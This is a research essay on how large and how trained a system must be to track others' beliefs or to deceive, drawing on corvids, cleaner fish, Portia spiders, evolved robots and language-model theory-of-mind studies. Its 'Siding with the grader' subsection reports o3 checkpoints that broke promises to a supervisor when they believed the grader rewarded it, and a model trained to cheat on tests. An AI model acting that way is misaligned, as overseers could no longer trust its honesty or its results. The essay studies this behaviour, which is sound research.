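Ravens provide some evidence that the evolutionary search was not as hard as 10⁴¹ operations suggests. If corvids and primates each evolved the ability to track what rivals see, and their common ancestor probably lacked it, then the ability evolved at least twice, which would be unlikely if it required a lucky accident. The two lineages also gained neurons independently. Kverková and colleagues identified only four major increases in neuron number relative to body size in over 300 million years, two among the ancestors of corvids and two among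 those of monkeys and apes.

However, Rössler and Auersperg describe repeated circuits in the bird pallium that resemble those in mammals and may come from a shared ancestor. If so, some of the hard steps happened only once, before the two lineages split, and the later steps were easier than evolving everything from scratch.

The better interpretation probably depends on the ability. Corvids may have an inherited specialisation for hiding food, so their lifetime totals probably leave out much of the computation that produced this skill. Explicit false-belief understanding in humans depends much more on learning. The deaf adults in Nicaragua improved at it as they learned new signs. The child's total should therefore include more of the computation behind the ability, although the capacity to learn a language is also partly inherited.

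### Which kind of scale the animals limit

The animal evidence most firmly limits how large the finished system must be. About 2.2 billion neurons are enough for a raven to change how it hides food depending on what rivals can see. If scrub jays have about as many neurons as Eurasian jays, 1.1 billion are enough to keep track of which rival saw which food. Counting errors could change these numbers, but probably by less than a factor of two. It is less clear how to describe what the birds understand.

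The limit is much looser when expressed in operations per second. For a raven, a fortieth of Carlsmith's range for humans is 2.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. His report mentions a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The middle estimate for a raven is a quarter of that, and the highest is equal to 25 such processors. There is no comparable conversion into parameters.

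Animals also put an upper bound on the amount of experience needed, but only for a learner that starts with what an animal inherits. Most children begin passing the verbal false-belief test by age four, and a raven needs at most a few years to develop its abilities. Neither period can be converted into a number of tokens, because children and ravens experience sights, sounds and their own actions rather than text.

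The limit on training compute is the weakest. Roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations should be enough for a learner that starts with everything a raven inherits, though uncertainty about brains means this range could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. For a network that starts from random values, the only limit animals provide is the computation done by evolution, which at 10⁴¹ operations is far too high to be a useful ceiling. The requirement could be close to the raven's lifetime total if engineers already have a good enough learning rule and suitable data, or far above it if they don't. Artificial networks are better evidence because researchers can start them from random values and record every operation used in training.

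## How simple can a deceiver be?

A very simple system can deceive if selection or reward favours deception and the situation stays much the same. Simulated robots controlled by 33 numbers have evolved to stop giving away where food is. Spiders whose brains would fit on a pinhead lure other spiders with false signals, and try new signals when the old ones fail. Nobody has yet shown that a system this small can extend its deception to a new kind of target or lie.

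### Cleaner fish with an audience

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats parasites off other reef fish, called its clients. It prefers their protective mucus, but eating that amounts to cheating. A client jolts when the cleaner bites it, and fish waiting nearby can see this and stay away. On busy reefs, cleaners therefore tend to cheat less when other clients are watching.

Some cleaners also exploit the fish that watch them. They calm a small client by stroking it with their fins. A larger fish that sees this comes over to be cleaned, and the cleaner bites it. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) say in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* that this works as tactical deception, because cleaners normally stroke a client to placate it or persuade it to stay.

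An earlier experiment found that cleaners do this more after an injection of cortisol, a stress hormone that signals a need for energy. Binning and colleagues injected cortisol or salt water into cleaners from two reefs near Lizard Island in Australia, one with three times as many client fish as the other. After cortisol, only the cleaners from the busier reef stroked small clients more and bit large clients more than small ones. Those from the quieter reef cheated more, especially with small clients.

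Binning and colleagues propose that cleaners learn to manage their audience on reefs with enough onlookers for it to matter, in which case cortisol does not just trigger an inherited behavior. But they compared only two reefs, which may differ in other ways, and the effect on stroking was barely significant (P = 0.049). The difference in biting came more from cleaners biting small clients less often than from biting large ones more often. The researchers also could not test how often a cleaner that stroked a small client went on to bite a large onlooker.

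Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, examined three cleaner fish and found that their brains averaged 35 milligrams and 46 million cells. That count includes cells that are not neurons, so a cleaner has at most about a twenty-fourth as many neurons as a Eurasian jay.

Brain structure may still matter among cleaners. *Brain morphology predicts social intelligence in wild cleaner fish* compared ten cleaners that solved a feeding task with ten that had not solved it after 200 trials, and reports that brain structure predicted success. But *Relative Brain and Brain Part Sizes Provide Only Limited Evidence* compared the bluestreak cleaner with five other wrasse species and found little evidence in its brain size that its manipulative behaviour is cognitively demanding.

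### A spider that tries out false signals

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in the victim's own web. A *Portia* plucks the silk with its legs and palps, sometimes imitating the struggles of a trapped insect, and the web's owner comes to investigate. According to Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, *Portia* tries different signals until one gets the response it needs, then repeats that one. This lets it deceive many kinds of spider, including some that could eat it.

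Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, but Cross and colleagues cite estimates of tens of thousands for much larger spiders. *Portia* could have more than its size suggests, since *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* notes that the brain region for learning and memory is larger in jumping and wolf spiders than in other arachnids. Even a million neurons would be less than a thousandth of a jay's total.

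*Portia* can also plan a route. In one experiment, each spider looked out from a tower at two displays it could not reach directly, one with lures made from dead prey and the other with pieces of leaf. To reach the lures, it had to climb down, walk away from them and choose the correct one of two walkways. The researchers removed both displays once the spider had left the tower, so it could not steer by sight. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the correct walkway on their only trial, without practice.

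Trial and error also helps *Portia* with problems unrelated to hunting. Researchers put spiders on an island in a tray of water. The spiders could leave by leaping or swimming, but only one method worked for each spider, because the researchers made waves that pushed it back if it used the other. *Portia* and five related species that also deceive prey by trial and error usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after a failure. Two related species that do not hunt this way showed no sign of solving the problem.

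Populations of a single *Portia* species differ in the same way. In the Philippines, spiders from a rainforest with many kinds of prey used trial and error more than spiders from a pine forest with fewer kinds, both when signalling to prey and when escaping from the island. Varied prey seems to favour a more general ability, even though the spiders' brains are presumably similar in size. The ability used in both tasks is simple, however, since a spider can solve the island problem by remembering only what it last tried and whether that worked.

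### Time in place of size

In another experiment, *Portia* looked at a group of prey, took a detour, and saw the prey again up to 21 minutes later. It was less likely to go on if one item had become two, or two had become three, but did not seem to notice a change from three to four. Vertebrates can judge about the same range of small numbers at a glance. *Portia* is much slower, usually taking a minute or longer, whereas primates normally respond within a few seconds.

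A small brain can make up for its size by taking more steps. If a task requires 100 comparisons, a brain with 100 comparison circuits can do them all at once, while a brain with one has to do them in sequence. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book on intelligence, suggests that the jumping spider *Portia* works this way, much as a language model can by writing out intermediate steps, in which case a large brain's main advantage would be speed.

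Taking more time only partly makes up for having a small brain. The brain must store its results between steps, so time cannot fully replace memory, and the target has to wait. A spider in its web may stay there for half an hour, but a raven hiding food may have only seconds before a rival arrives.

### Robots that evolved to hide food

Artificial systems allow a more exact answer, because researchers know every connection in them. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), simulated robots searched an arena three metres square. Food and "poison" both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot could emit blue light, which the others could see.

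A network with 11 inputs and three outputs controlled each robot. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and the third controlled the blue light. Every input connected directly to every output, so the network had 33 weights. At eight bits per weight, the controller fits in 33 bytes.

There were 1,000 robots in groups of ten, and their weights were random at first. In each generation, the program selected the 20% of robots with the highest individual scores, recombined and mutated their weights, and put their offspring into new groups at random. It ran for 500 generations, and the researchers repeated the whole process 20 times. The robots typically evolved as follows:

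1. They emitted blue light at random, about half the time.
2. They got better at finding food and gathered around it, so more blue light came from there.
3. Robots that moved towards blue light found food faster, and this attraction spread.
4. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. Selection now favoured robots that kept their light off near food.

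By the last ten generations, robots emitted light only about 13% of the time when near food, and 61.5% of them never emitted it there. The light did not disappear completely. As it became less informative, other robots followed it less, so a robot lost less by emitting it.

A network this simple can hide food with a single connection. In an almost identical controller from an earlier experiment, the light came on if

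*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀ > 0

where each *x* is a sensor reading and each *w* is a weight. A strongly negative weight on the food sensor keeps the light off whenever the robot is at the food. The robot does not need to detect whether anyone is watching.

That earlier experiment, reported in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), also produced actively misleading signals. The networks had 30 weights. Each group consisted of either genetically identical or unrelated robots, and selection acted on either whole groups or individuals. Identical robots selected as groups evolved honest signals, lighting up near food in 12 of 20 populations and near poison in the other eight.

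Unrelated robots that were selected individually tended to emit light far from the food. In 17 of 20 populations, other robots were still attracted to the light, probably because blue light had marked food earlier in their evolution. These groups did worse than groups that could not emit light. Luring rivals away from food is deception by Mitchell's definition. The honest and deceptive networks were the same size, so the difference came from how the researchers grouped and selected the robots.

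The computation was also tiny. A controller with 33 weights needs about 66 operations per step, two for each weight. In the later experiment, every robot had ten trials of 1,200 steps in each generation, so one full run of evolution took

66 × 1,200 × 10 × 1,000 × 500 ≈ 4 × 10¹¹ operations

This is about 300 million times less computation than training a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The figure leaves out the computation for simulating the arena and the robots' bodies, but it includes the networks' entire evolutionary history, which the lifetime totals for ravens and children do not.

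### Networks that play cooperation games

The robots respond almost entirely to what they sense at the moment. A deceiver usually needs some memory to mislead an opponent about its future behaviour. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let networks evolve such memory while playing games in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 6 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1.

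Each network received both players' scores from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes for computing and ten for storing earlier states. Mutations added and removed nodes. In each generation, 50 networks all played each other, and each network's chance of reproducing depended on its average score minus a penalty for its number of nodes, so an extra node helped only if it raised the score by more than it added to the penalty.

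Over 50,000 generations, the networks evolved strategies that nobody had programmed. Some became "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then defected, and some of these cooperated again after many defections. Other networks evolved to stop cooperating with opponents that almost always defected.

Selection for extra nodes was strongest when cooperation was beginning to spread, because networks then benefited from responding differently to different opponents. In the second game, this selection also grew stronger as more networks based their moves on what their opponents did. Pressure can therefore favour a larger network, so pressure and size are not simply rival explanations. These results fit the later comparison of 24 primate species by two of the same researchers, in which cooperation predicted deception. Even the largest network in the model, however, had only 20 nodes between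 its inputs and its output.

### When deceivers persist

Whether deception keeps benefiting the deceiver depends on how others respond. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) models this with 100 agents that choose from preset strategies. The model shows what keeps deceivers in a population, but not how simple a deceiver can be, because its agents have no neural networks.

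Five agents at a time can pay into a common pool, which the program triples and divides equally among the players. Defectors openly pay nothing and risk punishment. Deceivers pay nothing either, but pass for contributors. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. Deceiving takes effort, and for each agent to be deceived it costs

(1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

Trust is the share of the population that does not openly defect. If 30% openly defect and the deceivers' skill is 0.5, the deduction from a deceiver's payoff is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per target. This deduction is smallest where most agents seem honest.

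Without deceivers, agents that punished defectors took over almost completely. When deceivers could join in and nobody investigated them, they made up 29% of the population on average and open defectors another 32%. The most effective defence was to question other agents individually and punish both defectors and deceivers. It reduced deceivers to about 6% if agents always copied the better strategy, but only to 20% if they copied less reliably. Deception still took over if the deceivers' skill was close to its maximum.

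### A network that predicts mistaken agents

None of these artificial deceivers has to predict what a mistaken individual will do. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network, ToMnet, to do this. ToMnet is far smaller than a modern language model. It predicts the behaviour of agents in a grid from their observed movements, but it takes no actions in the grid itself, so it cannot deceive anyone.

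The agents were themselves networks. They earned the most reward by reaching a marked square and then going to their preferred object, one of four on the grid. They could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them. In 10% of cases, the four objects changed places as the agent reached the marked square. If this happened out of its sight, the agent at first continued as though nothing had moved. The ToMnet could see the whole grid. It learned from the behaviour of 40 agents, and the researchers tested it on 40 others.

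Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a version of the Sally story. An agent saw its preferred object but had to leave it to reach the marked square, and the object sometimes moved in the meantime. An observer that takes account of false beliefs should expect the agent to change course if it could see the move, but to head for the old place if it could not. They report that the ToMnet passed, although for this test they had trained it only on the agents' actions, not their beliefs.

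However, its training had included many unseen swaps, so the test was not a new kind of situation. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) repeated the main experiments with a version called ToMnet-N, with false-belief cases making up about 10% of its training. ToMnet-N predicted movements accurately, but apparently by recognising patterns from its training rather than by representing mental states. The paper also notes that such networks need millions of examples. *Readable Minds* (2026), a study of language models that play poker, notes that early networks of this kind needed supervised training on behaviour.

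The behaviour-rule objection also applies to the ToMnet. It is good evidence that a modest network trained specifically to predict what mistaken agents will do can learn to do so, but weak evidence that such a network understands belief in a way that would work in other situations.

### Fixed and flexible deception

d'Isa and colleagues, who filmed the dodging mice, ask whether a deception is instinctive, learned or creative. The same question separates the small systems in this section. Selection can fix a deception before an individual's life begins, or the individual can work one out on the spot. Learning from repeated success falls in between.

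| | Size | Where the deception comes from | What the individual can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 30 or 33 weights | Selection | Nothing, since its weights are fixed for life |
| Game-playing networks | Up to 20 nodes between input and output | Selection | Its moves, in response to the opponent's |
| Cleaner wrasse | Fewer than 46 million neurons | Probably learning | Which clients it strokes and bites, and when |
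| *Portia* | Probably tens of thousands of neurons | An inherited method of trial and error | Which signal it sends |

The robots are the least flexible of these deceivers. If their rivals used green light instead of blue, the robots' networks would have no input for it. The game-playing networks are more responsive, but they can only cooperate or defect, and each population evolved playing a single game. Cleaner fish deal with many species of client, but they are known to use only one form of deception.

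*Portia* comes closest to working out a deception on the spot. Unlike an animal with a fixed lure, it can find a signal that fools a spider it has never met. But it does this by trial and error, watching how the victim reacts, so it needs no idea of what the victim believes. It also sends all its deceptive signals through the silk of a web. The island experiment showed that it can use trial and error on another task, but that task involved no deception.

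Selection or reward is therefore enough to produce narrow deception in very small systems, provided they have a suitable signal to send or withhold. The robots' designers supplied the light, the sensors and an environment in which hiding food was an advantage.

### What would show flexible deception

To show flexible deception, a system this small would have to mislead a new kind of target in a new way, without further training or selection. Researchers could evolve robots that hide food by controlling their lights, then give them rivals that follow movement instead of light. A flexible deceiver would start leading these rivals away from the food, but only when they can see the robot and do not already know where the food is. A robot that always takes a detour could be following a fixed rule. A robot with only 33 weights could hardly pass this test, but researchers could make the networks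 larger until one did.

Animals could take similar tests. In a fish version of the goggles test, cleaner wrasse could learn from their own experience which of two similar-looking screens they can see through, and then serve a client while an onlooker is behind one of them. *Portia* could hunt an artificial spider that approaches only when the web has been still, so that *Portia*'s usual plucking would fail. If *Portia* kept still from the first trial after only watching the artificial spider, it would have done more than try signals until one worked.

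## What do language models show about size and training?

Language models do better on false-belief stories when they have more parameters and are trained on more text. Rewarding right answers during training can raise a very small model's score at far lower cost, but so far mainly on questions like those it was trained on. Training also affects strategic behaviour. As one OpenAI model went through reinforcement learning, its honesty came to depend more on what it believed its grader would reward.

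Comparisons between commercial models seldom separate the effects of size from those of training. A newer model tends to have more parameters, more training text and more post-training than the one it replaces, and the company often publishes none of these figures. Researchers therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose size is public, or compare versions of a single model.

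### The same stories for 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages based on 12 stories. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David watches her move it in half of the versions and is out in the other half. The passage stops just before its last word, either at "David thinks the wine is in the" or at "David goes to get the wine from the". A model is right if it gives the correct place a higher probability than the other. The passages also vary in which place they mention last, so a model gains nothing by always choosing that one.

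In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably with what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one of the passages were right 82.7% of the time.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. After adjustment for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (post-training on examples of instructions and good answers) had a detectable effect. But size, text and tuning together explained less than half of the variation between models. The best scores came from versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, although the sample included a model more than twice as large. Trott and colleagues also tried seven larger models, including some with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character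 knew, but none scored above 73.4%.

### Size helps only with enough text

Tests of a finished model cannot show when it learned something. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) therefore gave the same passages to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compared the OLMo 2 models with an older family, Pythia, which was trained on less than a tenth as much text. The table shows the models most relevant to the comparison, with training compute estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

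| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | False-belief passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | No better than chance |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | No clear improvement |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | Improved late in training |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Improved late in training |

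Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model must be large enough and trained on enough text, because Pythia 12B met only the first condition and OLMo 2 1B met only the second. The results may also fit a simpler description based on training compute. The two models that failed had about the same compute, and the two that improved had 7 to 18 times as much. Four models are too few to decide between these descriptions, especially as the two families were trained on different text.

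The models improved on false-belief passages long after they had learned grammar. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) report that OLMo 2 did well on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false-belief passages only after 12.5%, or 250 times as much text. Rivière and her colleagues saw the clearest gains in overall accuracy towards the end of the main training stage.

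Post-training helped OLMo 2 13B most in the hardest condition, where the character has a false belief and the passage ends with an action such as "goes to get". Nothing in that ending indicates that a belief is involved, so the model has to infer both that the character is mistaken and that the mistake will guide his search. Post-training typically uses far less text than pre-training, so this gain comes more from the kind of training than from the amount.

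### Better at false beliefs, worse at true ones

A single accuracy score can hide a bias. A model that always expects people to be mistaken would get every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that, among 17 open-weight models, larger ones did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones. The table gives their results for OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training. The last row, an average of the four conditions, doesn't exactly match Trott's figures, which are for the finished models.

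| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The 7B model nearly always named the object's real location when the passage used "goes to get", whatever the character had seen. When the passage used "thinks", the 13B model usually named the old location, even if the character had watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this bias from ordinary usage, because people tend to say "thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right. People completing the passages showed the same bias, about as strongly as a typical model in Trott's sample.

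Comparing true and false beliefs under the same wording removes the bias. With "goes to get", the 1B model named the old place only 2 percentage points more often when the character was mistaken than when he was not. The difference was 4 points for the 7B model, 44 for the 13B model and 58 for the 32B model. The three smaller models were all trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens, so the jump between 7B and 13B is good evidence that size matters when the amount of text is similar.

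Among the 17 models, instruction tuning partly corrected the weakness on false-belief tasks with action wording, but further training for step-by-step reasoning made it worse. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored only the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out any steps before answering.

### The compute behind OLMo 2 13B

OLMo 2 13B is the best performer whose developers have published enough to calculate its training compute with some confidence:

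6 × 13 billion parameters × 5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about three times the middle estimate for a child's brain by its fourth birthday, and well inside the range of that estimate. But the child's figure leaves out evolution, and the model's includes everything it learned from its text, such as history and computer code, most of which has nothing to do with false beliefs. A model trained on less material might reach the same score with a lower figure.

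A four-year-old and OLMo 2 13B differ much more in the amount of language they have learned from than in compute. If the child has heard 40 million words, the model was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many. The child also learns from watching people act, so this ratio does not measure how efficiently each learns overall.

More training compute also does not guarantee a better score on these passages. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 16 times the training compute of OLMo 2 13B, yet its instruction-tuned version scored 73.4%.

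### Stronger models on the classic tests

Open models of this kind perform well below the best language models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. All four answered every question correctly on three versions of the Sally story. On stories where one character has a belief about another's belief, only Grok 3 mini made a mistake. All four were also nearly perfect at explaining lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs. Developers have since released much stronger models.

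The same researchers wrote new stories with small changes that alter the correct answer, because earlier models had failed on such changes. The four models answered mostly correctly, but all of them failed one altered task, and only GPT-5 got partial credit on another. In the task they all failed, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude treated this as the classic test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Adu would presumably see that the flower was gone as soon as he came back into the room. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

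On the altered stories, Claude earned 71% of the available points with reasoning switched on and 50% with it off. The parameters were the same both times, so the difference came from computation done while answering, which training compute does not include. There were only 14 questions, but the result fits the idea that a system can partly make up for being small by taking more steps, as the spider *Portia* seems to do.

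These results show that a language model can pass the verbal tests that children pass at age four, and some much harder ones. They provide little evidence of how much size and training each contribute, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the size or training compute of the models involved.

### Rewarding small models for right answers

If training pressure matters more than size, a small model should improve a great deal when its training rewards theory of mind directly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt gained points for the right answer and for the required format, and lost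 points otherwise.

A computer script produced many of the stories, in which characters enter and leave a room and move an object. A first-order question asks where Ann thinks the object is, and a second-order question asks where Ann thinks Ben thinks it is. The researchers trained the models on questions up to the third order, along with stories from another collection, and then tested them on fourth-order questions.

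Training raised the smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions from 24% to 86%. GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, got 46%. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reached 88 or 89% after training, so size made little difference among the trained models.

The extra training was also very cheap. Each model went through 3,200 questions twice and made 16 attempts each time, or about 100,000 attempts in all. If a question and its answer take 1,000 tokens, that is about 100 million tokens. Producing or reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6 more, so the total for the smallest model is roughly

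8 × 0.5 billion parameters × 100 million tokens = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This is about a millionth of the compute used to train OLMo 2 13B. However, the small model's developer, Alibaba, had already pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes as much as 5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

Lu and colleagues doubted that the small models had learned to reason about minds. Models with up to 3 billion parameters wrote less and less during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter and often just repeated its conclusion. One of the 7-billion-parameter models kept writing out who knew what. When the researchers gave these notes to GPT-4o mini with the final conclusion removed, its accuracy rose from 31% to 77%.

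Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for the higher scores either, since ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, without any reasoning, raised the smallest model's score to 88%. Lu and colleagues concluded that models can solve these tests without reasoning about mental states.

### Why the gains did not carry over

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used a similar method to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on three sets of questions, separately and in every combination, which gave seven models. They tested each one on material it had not been trained on.

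The scripted stories produced the same kind of result that Lu and colleagues found. The table shows results for the model trained only on scripted questions of the first three orders.

| Order of the question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in the training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

A system that reasons through nested beliefs should do worse on questions with more levels of nesting. The model mostly did so before training, but afterward it did better on those questions than on simpler ones. Training only on fourth-order questions reduced its accuracy on first-order ones to 35%. Sarangi and Salam suspect that the model had learned patterns in the scripted stories, but they do not identify them.

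An example from Lu and colleagues suggests what such a regularity might be. It has five characters and asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is. The right answer is the place where the tangerine was when the first of these four left the room for good. A model could find it with that rule without considering anyone's belief about a belief. The rule might even get easier to follow as questions get longer. If a question names four of the five characters at random, it includes the first one to leave 80% of the time, compared with 20% if it names only one.

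The trained models did not improve on other kinds of material. They scored between 57% and 62% on OpenToM, a set of longer stories written by a language model, while the untrained model scored 59% when it reasoned step by step. Training on yes-or-no questions about who knew what in a conversation raised accuracy on those questions from 27% to over 90%. But the model did not get better at listing the characters who knew something in the same kind of conversation.

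The two studies disagree less than their results suggest, because their tests differed from the training material by different amounts. Lu and colleagues found gains on all three of their transfer tests: longer questions from the same script, another set of scripted stories, and practised story types rewritten in more natural language. Sarangi and Salam also found a large gain on longer questions, but none when both the stories and the questions changed. They tested only a 7-billion-parameter model, so they did not show that Lu's 0.5-billion-parameter model would fail too, but a model a fourteenth the size seems unlikely to transfer better.

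Reward can therefore easily give a small model a narrow skill, much as selection gave robots with 33 weights a way to hide food. Training carried over further in children, who were taught with misleading pencil boxes and then lied in a hiding game, but they had already learned about people in many other ways. A small model might still learn a broader ability from more varied training, since even the combined training sets contained only a few kinds of task.

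### Siding with the grader

Answering questions about a story is different from acting strategically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied strategic behaviour in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. All the checkpoints have the same size. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know how far a model acts on what it thinks its grader wants. The grader is the automated process that scores its answers. Their method has three steps:

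1. Write documents such as news articles and papers, which state that the grader rewards one thing and that the model's users or developers want the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare how often each does what the grader supposedly rewards.

For example, one copy might learn that the grader prefers a certain coding style, and the other that the grader dislikes it. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preferences. The comparison needs two copies because the documents might make a style more common just by mentioning it.

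On coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers. The model was therefore becoming more responsive to the grader in particular.

The researchers also gave the model a task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, after it had promised a supervisor not to use that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

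| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first case would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

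Size was constant, so it cannot explain the change. Training compute can't be ruled out, since a later checkpoint has had more of it, and OpenAI has not published how much. The same researchers also fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. The copies had the same size and the same kind of training, so the difference came from what the training favoured.

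Another version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat on tests to get a higher reward. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This behaviour is close to strategic deception. The late checkpoint adjusts its honesty to what it believes a grader wants, but Højmark and colleagues did not test whether it also tracks what the deceived supervisor knows. Both o3 and gpt-oss-120b are large models, so these experiments show what training pressure does at a given size, but not how small a model could be and still behave this way.

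### Do the tests measure theory of mind?

Researchers disagree about what a language model's success on these tests means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people, or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. Most claims that models have a theory of mind rely on matching answers, while most claims that they lack one rely on altered stories, which researchers use to check whether a model reaches its answers the way people do.

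Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees its reflection and touches a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognised itself or that the test is useless for children.

The behaviour-rule objection to animal experiments also applies to language models. A model that names the old place may represent David's belief or may only react to the word "thinks". Hu and colleagues warn that a model could also fail an altered story for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, because the story may measure general reasoning, much as the early ape tests may have measured self-control.

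Unlike apes, language models have been trained on text about the tests. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that the 192 passages were not in OLMo 2's training data, but many versions of the Sally story surely were. In their written reasoning, some of the models that de Haan and colleagues tested identified the story as a classic false-belief test.

Models also give incoherent answers that would be odd from a person who understood the story. Rivière and colleagues asked OLMo 2 13B about the character who moved the object and therefore knew where it was. When the sentence used "thinks", the model tended to choose the object's original place for her too. It could identify who had moved the object but not who had first put it in its original place, although the characters' beliefs depend on such facts.

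Researchers can examine and change a model's internal states far more precisely than an animal's. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that several models store the colour in one part of their internal state and use another part to select whether to answer about Anna's belief or about reality. By changing only the second part, they could make a model answer about reality when the question was about Anna's belief, or the reverse. They found the same mechanism in 7-billion-parameter models from three families.

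They also looked for the size at which models can infer a belief from what somebody saw. In one item, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. Three models with 3 billion parameters could not reliably say what colour Carol thinks the cup is, and their answers tended to be influenced by which colour came last. Three models with 7 billion parameters could, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. This boundary applies to models without special training on the task, since Lu's experiments show that a smaller model may do much better on a particular kind of question once it is rewarded for correct answers.

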